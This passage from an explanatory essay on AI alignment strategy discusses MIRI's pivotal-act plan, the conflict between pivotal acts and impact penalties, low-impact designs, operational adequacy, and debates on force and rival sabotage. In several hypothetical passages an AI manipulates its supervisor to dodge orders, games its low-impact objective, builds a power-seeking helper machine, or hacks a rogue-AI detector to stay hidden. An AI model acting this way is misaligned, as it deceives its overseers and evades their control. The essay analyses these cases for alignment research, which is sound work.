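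Developers can also write corrigibility into the rules they set for their models. A code of conduct might, for example, place human control ahead of capability, autonomy and completing the task. A model would then have to accept shutdown, and let a job fail if it could finish only by getting around the rules. If the chance that Mickey would switch off the broom lowered its plan's probability of success below 95%, the broom would have to report the problem and not interfere with the switch.

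Such a code would state which of the 2015 conditions should take priority when they conflict, but a ranking doesn't determine how much effort a model should put into keeping its helpers stoppable. Developers can train a model to follow the code and test whether it does, but they still can't inspect its reasons for obeying, and those reasons determine what it will do when it could disobey successfully.

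## Whether a pivotal act can have a small footprint

Two of MIRI's requirements for the first system seem to contradict each other. The system has to carry out a pivotal act, which changes the long-run future a great deal, but an impact penalty lowers the score of any plan that changes the world a great deal. A penalty strong enough to prevent large changes would also prevent the act, and one weak enough to allow the act would also allow a lot of harm.

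Yudkowsky raised this difficulty himself in his article on low impact, where he wrote that a pivotal act would in a certain sense have "a very vast impact on many galaxies that will not be turned into paperclips". He saw three ways for this to go wrong. The effect on the galaxies might be so large that the impact penalty no longer distinguishes a careful plan from a reckless one. The AI might carry out the act in the way that is least likely to work. Or it might succeed and then cancel the result, for example by building a device that creates hostile superintelligences at random until the danger returns to its old level.

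Others made the same criticism of impact penalties in general. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) argued that in an environment very sensitive to the agent's actions, a penalty either stops the agent from doing anything or is too weak to prevent side effects. Rohin Shah, then editor of the Alignment Newsletter, complained that work on impact measures usually did little to address whether the AI could still be useful. A LessWrong reader asked whether low impact could work at all for an order like "win this war", which unavoidably has many side effects. Most pivotal acts are closer to that order than to a simple task like filling a cauldron.

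### A task with a million units of impact

An invented example shows how serious the problem is. Suppose that certain success at the task scores 1, that the task unavoidably causes 1,000,000 units of impact, and that one flooded workshop counts as 1 unit. Doing nothing scores 0. If the penalty weight μ is one millionth or more, even certain success scores no better than doing nothing, so operators who want the act must set μ lower. Suppose they choose half a millionth:

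| Plan | Chance of success | Total impact | Score if all impact counts (μ = 0.0000005) | Score if the task's own impact is exempt (μ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful plan | 95.0% | 1,000,000 | 0.4500 | 0.950 |
| Plan that also floods 1,000 workshops | 95.1% | 1,001,000 | 0.4505 | −9.049 |

When all impact counts, the penalty for the floods is 0.0005 and the better chance of success is worth 0.001, so the AI floods the workshops. Raising μ to any value below one millionth doesn't help, because the penalty for the floods is still less than 0.001. If the penalty leaves out the task's own effects, the operators can set μ at 0.01. The penalty for the same floods is then 10, which is more than the whole task is worth.

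The weak penalty would still stop the AI from killing everyone. If that counts as a billion units, the penalty is 500 even at half a millionth per unit, and no gain on the task could offset it. But the penalty doesn't prevent harm that is much smaller than the act's own impact. If destroying a city counts as 10,000 units, the AI would destroy one to raise its chance of success by one percentage point.

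The table also relies on impacts adding up. *Low impact versus low side effects* describes what could happen when the AI can't keep the world close to how it would have been if the AI had done nothing. The AI then has to choose among different ways of being far from that world, and people may neither like nor understand its choice. For example, it might take control of everyone's brain, accept a small penalty for the metal this puts in people's heads, and then direct human behaviour so that everything else stays close to its expected course.

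### Finding the right weight

Nobody would know in advance how many units of impact a pivotal act causes, so the operators would have to find μ by some kind of trial. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with μ so large that the AI does nothing and lowering it until the AI acts. They don't think this is safe, because the operators might lower μ a million times with no result and then skip the whole safe range in the next step. A safe range may not even exist. If people can see that the AI did something, the news could affect economic policy and the future development of AI, so every visible action could have a large impact.

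Too high a weight can also stop an ordinary job. *Test cases for impact regularisation methods*, collected by the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan, includes the example of grinding wheat for bread. A baker can correct that mistake the next day, but operators who set the weight too low for a pivotal act may not get another chance.

Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, disliked the idea of giving people a slider with "safety" at one end and "capability" at the other and hoping they leave it near "safety". He preferred mild optimization as a backup, though he admitted that a mild optimizer could negligently cause a catastrophe that a low-impact system would try hard to avoid.

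A penalty formula can also fail whatever its weight. Yudkowsky once saw a proposed penalty on a whiteboard that was a fraction whose denominator could come very close to zero, which would make the penalty enormous in some extremely unlikely cases. A one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion-unit penalty adds 1,000 to the expected penalty, so the AI would spend its effort making that chance even smaller and neglect its job.

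*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) makes the weight less arbitrary. It builds on attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in an AI's ability to achieve various goals, but replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts while the system runs. It also gives formal guarantees about how often the system breaks its limits. Such guarantees are useful for a system that makes thousands of similar decisions, but much less so for an act that happens once, because a single violation could be catastrophic.

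Nayebi's design in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks deference to people, access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and a bounded task reward in strict order, so no amount of success at the task can justify more impact. But if the low-impact part counted the effects of a pivotal act, the system would do nothing. Exempting the effects that people want is therefore even more important under a strict ranking than under a trade-off between impact and success.

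*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) measured the trade-off in AI agents based on language models. The agents could do one another favours, some of which were traps that could harm an absent team. A penalty for harmful favours reduced harm among the trap favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. This is a fairly small loss of helpfulness, but more than half of the harm remained, and these agents were only doing office-scale work.

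Testing a penalty before relying on it is also risky, because a failed test of a powerful AI could be fatal. *Impact measure testing with honey pots and myopia* suggests making the agent care only about the next few steps and offering it a huge reward for something drastic, such as blowing up the moon. If the penalty works, the agent shouldn't go after the reward. For a pivotal act, the operators would have to run this test with the penalty at the very low weight that the act requires. Passing would show that the penalty stops the AI from blowing up the moon, but not that it would prevent less drastic harm, such as destroying a city.

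### Physical footprint and eventual consequences

"Impact" has two senses in the objection. Arbital defines a pivotal act by the difference it makes a billion years later, while a coarse-grained penalty, which tracks facts such as air pressure and share prices, can measure an act's physical footprint over the next month. A printed proof has almost no footprint, even if it eventually changes history. Some proposals rely on this difference. *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* describes AIs that buy time as meant only to perform a pivotal act that removes the time pressure, not to reorganise the world.

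The two senses give very different numbers. Suppose the penalty counts everything for a billion years, and the act saves about as much as extinction would destroy, so each counts as a billion units. Then μ has to be below one billionth. If it is half a billionth, the penalty for killing everyone is only 0.5, which is less than success is worth, so the penalty no longer rules out even extinction. Now suppose the penalty counts only the physical footprint over the next month, and the act needs 100 units of it. The operators can set μ at 0.005, and the penalty for flooding a thousand workshops is then 5, which is more than success is worth.

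Burning all GPUs would have a large footprint in both senses. It needs machines in every country that has data centres, and anyone who follows the stock market would notice it. A commenter on *Pivotal act intentions*, a post that criticises such plans, points out that someone would also have to stop people from making new chips. To do that without society collapsing, the project would probably have to become the government or win over existing governments. The commenter doubts that an AI able to do all this safely would be much easier to build than a fully Friendly one. A gene therapy that raises everyone's intelligence would be slower and gentler, but it would still alter billions of bodies.

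The fifty uploaded researchers have a much smaller footprint. Their project needs a scanner, a building full of computers and a lot of electricity, and for the first few days it might hardly show up on a coarse-grained measure. An AI that searches data centre records for forbidden training runs, or finds flaws in important software, could also keep its own footprint small if people do the enforcement and repairs. An AI that only writes down a design or a proof has the smallest footprint. In general, the footprint shrinks as the AI supplies more information and does less of the physical work, but this leaves people with more to do afterwards and more chances to fail.

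Like Christiano's one-hour limit, a measure that stops after a month gives the AI no reason to avoid later harm. The operators need a period long enough for hidden harm to appear but short enough to end before the good consequences begin. Some acts may have no such period. The uploads would do 27 years of thinking on their first day, so the world might start to change before the effects of a slow-acting mistake in the scanner appeared.

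### Permitting named consequences

The operators could list the consequences they want instead of ignoring everything after a certain date. For a cancer cure, Yudkowsky suggested permitting people to notice that they feel healthier, and permitting the population to grow and use more resources. The AI would then keep all its other effects as small as possible. He thought this might be enough if a task has only a few good consequences that need permission.

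However, a cure or an invention can have too many good consequences to list. On the podcast AXRP, Filan asked Krakovna about an AI that invents something like the internet, whose value lies in everything people later do with it. She agreed that it would be hard to specify all those effects and to separate them from side effects. She suggested resetting the comparison once the task is complete as one possibility, though she called it a bit hacky. The AI would then compare its actions with a world that already has the cure, so it would have no reason to take the cure away. This also requires a clear point at which the task is complete. The uploads reach that point when they start running, but a permanent ban on new chips is never complete.

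Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal diagram, a map of what leads to what, so that the penalty counts the effects of the AI's methods but not those of the completed goal. This works well for the self-replicating pink paint. The owner noticing the car's new colour is an effect of the goal, so it is exempt, while the paint's spread is caused by the tiny machines in it, so it counts. The proposal needs an accurate diagram and a goal with a definite end state, and Lindner and colleagues leave other kinds of task as an open problem. A pivotal act would be a hard case even with a good diagram. If governments panic after every large AI project stops, the cause might be the stop itself, the way the AI brought it about, or both.

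Yudkowsky considered exempting the consequences that most ways of completing the task would have, a rule that doesn't need a diagram. If an AI were asked to paint a car pink, the rule would exempt the owner noticing, but not machines consuming the neighbourhood, because only a few ways of painting the car lead to that. But people who ask an AI to shut down a nuclear power station want it to release as little radioactivity as it can, not the typical amount. The rule could be much worse for a pivotal act, since most ways of stopping every AI project on Earth may well be violent.

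Turner has argued that a robust measure of which impacts are good would already solve alignment, because an AI could aim for the good ones. This objection is strong against a general measure but weaker against a list of one act's expected impacts, because the operators can list an impact, such as some computers no longer working, without a general theory of what is good.

People using an AI for a pivotal act need to know what the act involves. One critic of pivotal acts complains that nobody has outlined a perfect one, and that people with only a narrow superintelligence would have to work out the details themselves, which are likely to be horribly complicated. If people leave the details to a more general AI, they can't write a useful list of permitted consequences, because they haven't seen the plan.

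An AI that plans across several orders could also influence its operators to approve convenient consequences or give it easier work. In one of Filan's test cases, an AI finishes its daily job and works out that tomorrow its supervisor will probably ask for something that radically changes the world, such as a new ice age. Its impact penalty gives it a reason to spend the evening manipulating the supervisor into asking it to set the table for lunch instead. Filan believed that every published method failed this test in its default form. A reader suggested that methods that compare each action with inaction from that moment on might pass. Filan disagreed at first, then withdrew his argument. If the reader is right, some designs avoid the problem. In the others, the penalty would make the AI work against being ordered to carry out a pivotal act, which is the task MIRI wanted to build it for.

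### Reporting large effects to the operators

The operators could instead review the plan's largest expected effects before granting exemptions. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the AI treat a high penalty as a sign that it should ask for feedback, rather than weighing the penalty against success. In the worked example, the operators would approve the million units they had seen in the plan, and every unit beyond those would add the full 0.01 to the penalty.

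This seems the most promising way to grant an exemption, since nobody has to define good consequences in general, but it is slow. The ten checkers in Yudkowsky's example can look at 440 items a day, most of them quickly. If a plan to halt AI development worldwide had 100,000 effects worth reporting, they would need about seven and a half months, and a rival project might not wait that long. Grace's objection to previews also applies, since approval covers only what the AI describes.

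Another result from *The Helpful Agent Problem* supports giving agents specific information about harm. An automatic check reported errors that the agents' earlier actions had caused, and one version identified which piece of code had broken which test. The results suggest that this helped the agents keep granting favours while choosing safer ways to do so. Software has tests that fail when something breaks, but people have no comparable test to run beforehand on a plan to change the course of history.

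### Getting high impact from low-impact AIs

Armstrong and Levinstein knew that a low-impact AI might do too little to be useful, and they designed three ways to allow one particular large effect.

The simplest is to exempt the AI's output. The AI sits in a box and sends out one message, O. If the AI never starts, another device sends a random message instead, so every possible message has at least a tiny chance of appearing either way. The penalty then compares worlds in which people received the same message:

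R = max |P(cell | AI on, O) − P(cell | AI never on, O)|

Each cell is a group of possible worlds that match on all the facts the designers track. Suppose O is a design for a brain scanner. If the random device had printed the same design, people would have built the same scanner, so the scanner's effects cancel out and the AI isn't penalized for them. If the AI escapes from its box, that effect has no counterpart in the world where the random device printed the design, so the AI receives the full penalty for it.

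This removes the contradiction for any pivotal act that the AI can deliver as a message, but, as Armstrong and Levinstein stress, it doesn't make the message safe. A scanner design with a hidden purpose also cancels out. All the remaining danger is in the design, which the operators have to judge themselves.

Their second method also restricts the message, by comparing only worlds in which people later announce that the advice worked. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand shares, and a device picks one at random if the AI never starts. A year later, people announce whether the chosen share did better than all the others. Without the AI, the chance of that announcement is 1 in 1,000, which is low but not strange. The AI must keep the world close to one in which people made a lucky choice. Armstrong and Levinstein call this a "probability pump", because the AI makes likely a result that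 people might have reached anyway. The announcement is only a condition for the comparison. An AI whose goal was to make people announce success would be very dangerous, because it could cause the announcement without picking the best share.

The method works only if success is reasonably possible without the AI. If researchers had a thousand research plans and one of them would solve alignment, an AI could pick out that plan this way, provided people could later tell that it had worked. But if the design of a new molecular machine involves 1,000 yes-or-no choices and only one combination works, the chance of finding it at random is about 1 in 10³⁰¹. A world in which people had such luck would be so bizarre that staying close to it offers little reassurance. So the method is best at choosing between options that people already have, while Yudkowsky expected a pivotal act to require something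 they could not find on their own.

The third method divides the job between two AIs. In the example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and people need two coordinates to aim a laser at it. One AI, Alice, computes the x-coordinate, and the other, Bob, computes the y-coordinate. Alice considers only worlds in which Bob is switched off, even if she is almost certain that he is on. In those worlds the laser misses because nobody has the y-coordinate, so her answer has a low impact and she gives it. Bob reasons the same way about Alice. People then combine the two answers and save the planet, although neither AI would have agreed to do so alone. Escaping from her box would have a large impact even with Bob off, so Alice's penalty still forbids it.

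The trick works only while the AIs can't observe each other. If Alice were a robot that saw Bob working, she would have to act as if he were off, and nobody can say what she would do. Armstrong and Levinstein wondered whether such AIs could learn a general idea of low impact, such as "don't take over the world", and build helpers that follow it in every situation. But an AI might learn the rule "if the other AI is off, nothing happens, and if it is on, a nuclear war starts". This rule has a low impact in every world the AI's goals cover, and Armstrong and Levinstein found no easy way to exclude it.

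People also have to know what a correct answer is. Commenting on Armstrong's post *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that people with an exact mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid could use a safe mathematical oracle to solve the problem without this arrangement. If the AI has to work out the physics itself, a "correct" coordinate might be one that affects the world in a way nobody intended. The same problem would arise if two AIs each designed half of a molecular machine. If people understand the problem well enough to define each half, they hardly need the arrangement, but it protects them much less if they don't.

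### Objectivity, safety and usefulness

Shah thought these difficulties had a general cause. He wanted an impact measure to be objective (independent of human values), to prevent every catastrophe, and to leave the AI able to do useful things, but he doubted that any measure could meet all three requirements. Meeting two is easy. For example, if the task score can't exceed 1, a penalty of 1.01 for any action is objective and keeps the AI from causing a catastrophe, but the AI never does anything.

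Lindner and colleagues' paper uses the example of a chemical plant to show why an objective measure is hard to make useful. An AI runs the plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose two processes make the same amount of product, but one releases ten tonnes of oxygen and the other releases one tonne of poison. The AI chooses the process that releases poison. Increasing the penalty doesn't change this choice until the penalty is so high that the AI stops the plant altogether.

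Turner was less pessimistic. He replied that nobody had yet named a goal that attainable utility preservation rules out completely, only particular ways of reaching goals, and that two months of work by one person was a poor basis for calling something impossible. As an example of such a goal, Shah offered designing a robot to care for the elderly, since the design might also help people build an unaligned AGI. He also argued that an AI under Turner's penalty couldn't stop an asteroid from wiping people out, even if it knew people wanted it to. A pivotal act is similar, except that the AI would have to stop another AI instead of an asteroid.

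Turner later guessed, with low confidence, that designers may be able to get only two of three things: large effects, no need for a ready-made description of the world, and very few assumptions about values. If so, an AI could have large good effects and still avoid catastrophes if its designers supplied the description. Krakovna agreed with Shah that a measure without any human values probably can't be useful, but she didn't think this mattered much. Designers can put some human preferences into the measure, for example by choosing which facts it tracks. A separate low-impact term might also be easier for people to inspect than one learned goal that covers everything.

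Wei Dai distinguished safety methods that aim at "safe for general use" from those that aim at "safe enough to use for x-risk reduction", a distinction that fits MIRI's plan well. He complained that researchers don't always make clear which they mean. He thought that real side effects are too complicated for any measure to capture, and that Turner's method aims only to prevent catastrophic ones. People shouldn't use an AI that is safe only in this sense to invent better widgets or help someone's career, because the damage it does along the way wouldn't be worth it, but they might still reasonably use it to reduce existential risk.

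By Dai's lower standard, the weak penalty in the worked example looks much better. It allows flooded workshops and perhaps a ruined city, but it prevents extinction as long as the measure ranks extinction far above the act. Yudkowsky's own standard for a first AGI, a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, was lower still. So the contradiction is a smaller problem for MIRI's plan than for the hope of a low-impact AI for everyday use. The operators would still have to decide how much harm to other people their act justifies.

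### Limiting power instead of change

Christiano questioned whether low impact was the right aim. He wanted AI to help people negotiate, enforce agreements on dangerous technology and build better-aligned AI. He expected things to go wrong gradually, as the world changed faster and people lost control of it, and he didn't see how that outcome involved more impact than the help he wanted. In his view, low impact suits a world where people could use AI to transform it, have decided not to, and fear doing so by accident. He considered such a world unlikely. But this describes the world after a successful pivotal act or an international halt quite well, so low impact may be more useful after the acute risk period than for ending it.

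Turner answered that a good impact measure would keep each AI from changing the world very much, which could slow things down, and might make it possible to build oracles that help with alignment research. He acknowledged that using the oracles' answers wouldn't by itself be low impact. His doubt about the whole strategy was that if everyone knows how to build powerful AI and nobody knows how to align it, the first person to set the penalty too low or remove it "ends the game". *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* adds that a low-impact AGI might not be able to compete with systems that have no penalty. MIRI's plan is less exposed to this problem than most, because its system only has to stay ahead until it completes one task.

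Turner's most direct answer to the contradiction is to penalise an AI for gaining power rather than for changing things. He compared rotating a distant, unreachable shell of the universe with ruining the Earth. The rotation moves far more matter but hardly affects what anyone can do. He conjectured that badly chosen goals tend to lead to catastrophe because power is useful for achieving them. If that is right, an AI that gains nothing from becoming more powerful has little reason to cause a catastrophe. Because the penalty would apply to the AI's own abilities, a pivotal act could change the future of the galaxies without conflicting with the penalty.

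But stopping a rival can make the AI more powerful than it would otherwise have been. If a hostile superintelligence would destroy the AI next year, preventing this keeps the AI's options open, just as disabling an off switch would. A task-directed AGI may avoid this problem, because its operators will switch it off after the job in any case. If the AGI takes the shutdown into account, defeating the rival adds little to what it could later achieve.

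Someone still has to be powerful enough to stop the other projects. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, power is at least partly rivalrous, meaning that one of them can get its way only if the others can't prevent it. Ending other people's AI projects against their will is an example. Using uploaded researchers to solve alignment doesn't involve this kind of rivalry, at least until somebody has to make the rest of the world use the solution.

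An AI could give its operators a design and shut down, leaving the power with them as intended, and Turner's penalty wouldn't count what they did with the design. An AI could use the same loophole to build a second machine that gains power for it. The penalty doesn't distinguish between the two cases, so the operators would need some other way of knowing whether a design serves them. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes basing an AI's decisions on measures of human power, so its decisions would at least depend on who benefits. The paper leaves open how to estimate those measures in large environments and who counts as human.

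Engineers couldn't rely on any of these measures for a pivotal act today. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) says impact measures are limited to fairly simple environments such as grid worlds, partly because they require the AI to observe the whole state of its surroundings. An AI that only writes designs in a sealed box is closer to those conditions than one that acts across the planet. If it succeeds, the people who receive its design can stop everyone else, and no impact penalty applies to what those people do.

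## Who would carry out the act, and what MIRI proposed later

If a task-directed AGI always obeys its operators, its safety depends on who they are. In its 2017 chain of eight steps, MIRI therefore called for an "operationally adequate" project to build the first one. Such a project would have strong security, keep dangerous discoveries to itself, and answer to trustworthy leaders committed to the common good. It would also put alignment first and have the resources to stay well ahead of its rivals. MIRI believed no existing project met all these conditions, but it saw various ways one could.

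Yudkowsky was blunter in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which he wrote that November for an AI researcher who had asked what a good project would look like. He complained that researchers who wanted to serve the common good had no such project to join, or even one that came close. He published the document four and a half years later (Yudkowsky, 2022).

### Six requirements

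For each requirement, Yudkowsky described what a token effort would look like and what would be adequate:

| Requirement | Token effort | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody in control opposes the very idea of alignment | The whole board understands the danger and lets technical staff prepare to erase the disks in case it ever tries to release the AI |
| Closed research | Staff may keep some code and ideas secret | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and people learn only what they need to know |
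| Security | Strangers can't wander through the building | Major governments can't quietly steal the code without an unusual effort |
| Common good | Leaders don't openly praise dictatorship with themselves in charge | Leaders commit themselves to something like coherent extrapolated volition in the long run, and to not harming humanity in the short run |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely understand that AIs don't automatically do what the boss wants | A technical lead who can invent deep new safety measures has almost unlimited influence |
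| Resources | The project can attract more money and researchers | It is two years ahead of everyone else |

The demands for secrecy and a long lead come from Yudkowsky's expectation that the project would spend at least a year with an AGI it couldn't yet align well enough for even the smallest useful pivotal act. During that time, anyone with the code could remove the safety measures, run the system at full power and destroy the world. He thought a leak of the main ideas would be nearly as bad, because he guessed that a rival could use them to build an unaligned AGI with a tenth of the labour.

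Yudkowsky warned that if two rival projects merged to gain a long lead, the combined project would be only as good as the weaker of the two on each requirement. For example, if a secretive group joined an organisation where some people publish freely, the organisation as a whole would still be open, even if the group inside it stayed secretive.

He considered the alignment mindset the hardest requirement, because people with only ordinary caution can't recognise someone with more. A rich sponsor who wanted to start a good project would therefore probably hire the wrong people. In the world of 2017, he wrote, success on this point essentially required trusting him or Soares, though he wouldn't rule out a project with Christiano in technical command. That may have been an honest estimate, but it makes the standard almost useless to an outsider, because a company that wanted to know whether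 it was adequate would have had to accept the judgement of two people at the institute that had set the test.

Yudkowsky didn't look to governments for help. He thought a project would struggle to get military-grade security without also getting commanders it couldn't trust. He labelled as "unrealistic" the level of resources at which a single worldwide project could spend ten extra years on alignment. He advised people not to attempt such a project because he thought they would probably just create another dangerous competitor. If the project did align an AGI, he thought its likely commanders might use it to bring about something worse than extinction. His best hope was Google's AI company DeepMind, provided that it closed its research, improved its security and put a trustworthy group in charge. He thought OpenAI was further behind.

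### Moral hazard

In economics, moral hazard means that people can gain by taking risks that others bear. The operators of a task-directed AGI would be in this position every time they gave it an order. The builders of a sovereign would face their greatest temptation once, when they chose its goal, because it would take no orders from them afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that each order to a task-directed AGI carries an independent 1% risk that the operators will misuse the AGI for their own ends. After 200 orders, the chance that they have done so at least once is about 87%.

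The safety measures in the rest of the plan don't help much with this problem. Operators who can exempt a consequence from the impact penalty can exempt a harmful one, and they can change a corrigible system's instructions. Technical success even makes the problem worse in one respect, because a would-be dictator needs an AI that can be directed.

If the system did one job and stopped, its operators wouldn't get 200 orders, but in 2017 Yudkowsky described why they might keep using it. He expected the first task-directed AGI to be far weaker than a superintelligence, partly because its designers would have given up capability to keep it understandable. It couldn't defend the world against a superintelligence that somebody else created, so its operators would have to prevent anyone from creating one. That would require such close supervision of every other AGI project that it would be simpler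 and safer to run any further jobs on the original system. A single group would therefore have a lasting veto over everything people did with AGI.

Even if the first system had no opinion about the long run, it might not leave the future open, because its operators could block anything they disliked, including uploading, raising human intelligence, or a later AI that carries out coherent extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky gave the example of a decision on Earth that uploaded people aren't real people. If uploads later made up 99.9% of all thinking beings, almost everyone would live without civil rights, which he thought could be much worse than extinction. He added that a vote wouldn't make this legitimate if it left nearly everyone unable to vote.

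So the plan needed operators who would hold this power for years and then give it up, or at least use it only to prevent disasters. Yudkowsky's requirements for command and the common good describe their character. He said much less about what anyone else could do if the operators changed their minds.

### Critch's case against intending a pivotal act

In 2022 Andrew Critch, who had helped write MIRI's 2016 research agenda, argued that a project would do harm just by planning such an act. He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets every project continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But he didn't agree that the first group with a safe AGI should therefore shut the others down by force. His examples of force included hacking into their computers, sending tiny robots to destroy their chips, mass media campaigns, and threats.

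A company with this intention has to recruit people who will tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Critch expected other organisations to avoid working with it. As the company grew and its staff knew one another less well, they would become suspicious of one another too, particularly of new colleagues who brought in ordinary outside opinions. If they eventually got a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

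The plan would also affect rivals long before anyone carried it out. People change jobs and talk, so other companies would learn that this one was willing to destroy their property. They would also have reason to fear for their safety, since an attack on a data centre could go wrong. Critch thought this fear would make them hurry and take more risks to build AGI first. Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, added that the company's chief executive should be nervous too, because an employee willing to break the law for the greater good might leave with the AI on a memory stick and use it against the company.

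Critch thought the argument for force relied on the mistaken assumption that the AI company has to do everything itself. On the way to AGI, the company will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it can demonstrate to influential people who have no stake in the race. Some of them may then help to regulate it. Critch wanted humanity to have ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI escaping onto the internet, but he objected to AI developers planning to build and use them.

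As an alternative, Critch proposed aiming for a "pivotal outcome" through a process shared among many states and companies. In his example, the internet becomes much more secure, and a network of devices can fire electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed the network on the world, but a pivotal process if some companies designed the devices and several countries installed them on their own territory. Critch acknowledged that people might fail to coordinate, but considered a shared process safer and more practical than leaving everything to one institution.

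### The replies from Yudkowsky and Bensinger

Yudkowsky asked Critch who would run the worldwide dictatorship in charge of the pulse devices, how it would monitor every computer, and what it would do to countries that refused. He had used "burn all GPUs" as an example to be frank about how frightening such acts are. He thought Critch's proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vaguer.

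Another reader suspected that a pulse device without a nuclear warhead would still need explosives, so the network would in effect fire a missile whenever it flagged a suspected rogue AI. A false alarm could kill people, and a strike on a suspect computer in China or Russia could start an international crisis. Yet another reader argued that recognising a rogue AI is so complicated that the software for it would almost certainly have flaws. The AI could hack the detector and suppress its alarm until the AI had moved to computers that the pulses couldn't reach.

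These are serious problems for the network, but Critch used it as an illustration and set aside whether it would work. His main distinction still holds, since twenty governments that each enforce a rule at home are less likely to abuse their power together than one company that enforces it everywhere. Yudkowsky's questions show that sharing the work doesn't remove the need for force, because somebody still has to deal with a twenty-first government that refuses to enforce the rule.

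Rob Bensinger was glad to have processes as an option, but he didn't want people to rule out acts before comparing the two. He suggested looking for acts that were less destructive than burning chips and easier to align. His example was a larger version of Yudkowsky's uploaded researchers, with thousands of fast copies of the best thinkers. They might be able to follow AI progress worldwide and step in precisely where something dangerous was about to happen. This would make the uploads a kind of police force, so Critch's worries about other people's property would partly apply again.

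Bensinger also argued that a choice can make an organization less likely to cause harm itself while making harm more likely overall. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration held back tests for the virus. This reduced the harm from bad tests, but he thought the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a careful AGI project that refuses to attempt a pivotal act is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but its refusal may make a disaster more likely if a careless project is only a few years behind. He expected careful projects to be slower than careless ones even without extra steps, so he was very reluctant to add any. And if people felt unable to discuss pivotal acts, a team that turned out to need one would have to improvise it at the last minute.

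Neither Critch nor Bensinger put numbers on the most important comparison, which is how likely one project acting alone is to succeed relative to a group of governments. One reader complained that Critch had listed the problems of acting alone without showing that it was any easier to get the major governments to act together, and thought acting alone was more likely to succeed by several orders of magnitude. If the chances were 20% for one project and 2% for a group of governments, the fear and racing that Critch describes would have to cut the project's chances by a factor of ten to make the two equal. Critch answered that his critics kept judging only the act itself and ignoring what years of planning it would do to the world. This is a fair correction, but it doesn't settle how large the effect is.

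A third participant gave pivotal acts only a 2–5% chance of being the solution and expected success to come from many smaller changes. Bensinger's estimate was much higher because he thought disaster was nearly certain without some decisive event.

### A political problem in technical form

Another critic thought the idea treats a political problem as a technical one, because a ban on building AGI restricts what people may do. Either people agree to the ban and enforce it against a minority who break it, or a minority uses overwhelming power to impose it on everyone else. In the critic's view, "pivotal act" is a euphemism for the second option. Machines that destroy only chips may never kill anyone, but they are still a weapon, and people would object to being threatened with it. If the world agreed to the act first, it would be ordinary regulation enforced by unusual means.

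A defender pointed out that regulation might not be much gentler, since governments would also need quite authoritarian powers to stop people from training a dangerous AI across thousands of home computers. The critic agreed, and called it a choice between bad options. The objection still counts against a secret plan by one company, because people who haven't consented will resist and the company has to be strong enough to overcome them. A different reader described a trade-off between technical ability and political power, in which an unlimited amount of either would make the other unnecessary. Any realistic plan needs some of both, and the less consent it has, the more powerful its AI must be, which makes the AI harder to align.

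Even a successful act might not give people the long period of reflection that MIRI wanted. The post about shutting down competing AI projects, originally titled *A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time*, distinguishes external time pressure, which comes from rivals, from internal time pressure, which remains after the rivals are gone. For example, a coalition that controls the only AGI might expect to fall apart within a year, and its members might rush to launch a sovereign while they still have a say in its goal.

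In a scenario that the post's writer added later, an AI stops all unauthorised projects with the approval of the UN Security Council, and voters must then quickly choose a goal for a sovereign. Nearly all the candidate goals are good, but one adds up everybody's preferences in a way that looks fair and has a hidden flaw. It would lead the AI to gently persuade people to die out over a few dozen generations. Nobody would object, because most people would live long and pleasant lives and attitudes would change too gradually to notice. The scenario assumes a great deal, but it shows a real gap in the 2017 chain. Ending the danger from other projects doesn't by itself produce a stable period, since the people who ended it can still hurry one another.

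### Why rivals might not allow the lead

Yudkowsky worried mainly that a foreign government would steal the project's code. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that rival states would also have good reason to sabotage the project. If one country was about to gain a decisive lead in AI, the others could expect it either to dominate them or to lose control of the system and harm everyone. They would therefore act before it gained that lead. They might begin with spying and cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and bomb the data centres if nothing else worked. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

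This problem is particularly difficult for MIRI's plan because the project has to use its lead to work on safety. A team that finishes an AGI and uses it the next day gives its rivals little time to react, but a team that spends one or two years aligning it is exposed throughout. Following Yudkowsky's advice more closely makes that period longer. Announcing that the team will perform only one limited task wouldn't help much if the task was to shut down everyone else's projects.

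The argument depends on rivals noticing in time and being confident enough to attack. A state can see a huge data centre from space, but it can't see how close the software inside is to a breakthrough, so it may wait too long or attack a harmless project. Threats might also lead a government to hide or defend its data centres instead of giving up the race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed deterrence alongside limits on access to AI chips and continued national competition in AI, not a general halt. But if every leading country can expect its rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance, each loses less by agreeing not to make one.

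### How MIRI changed course

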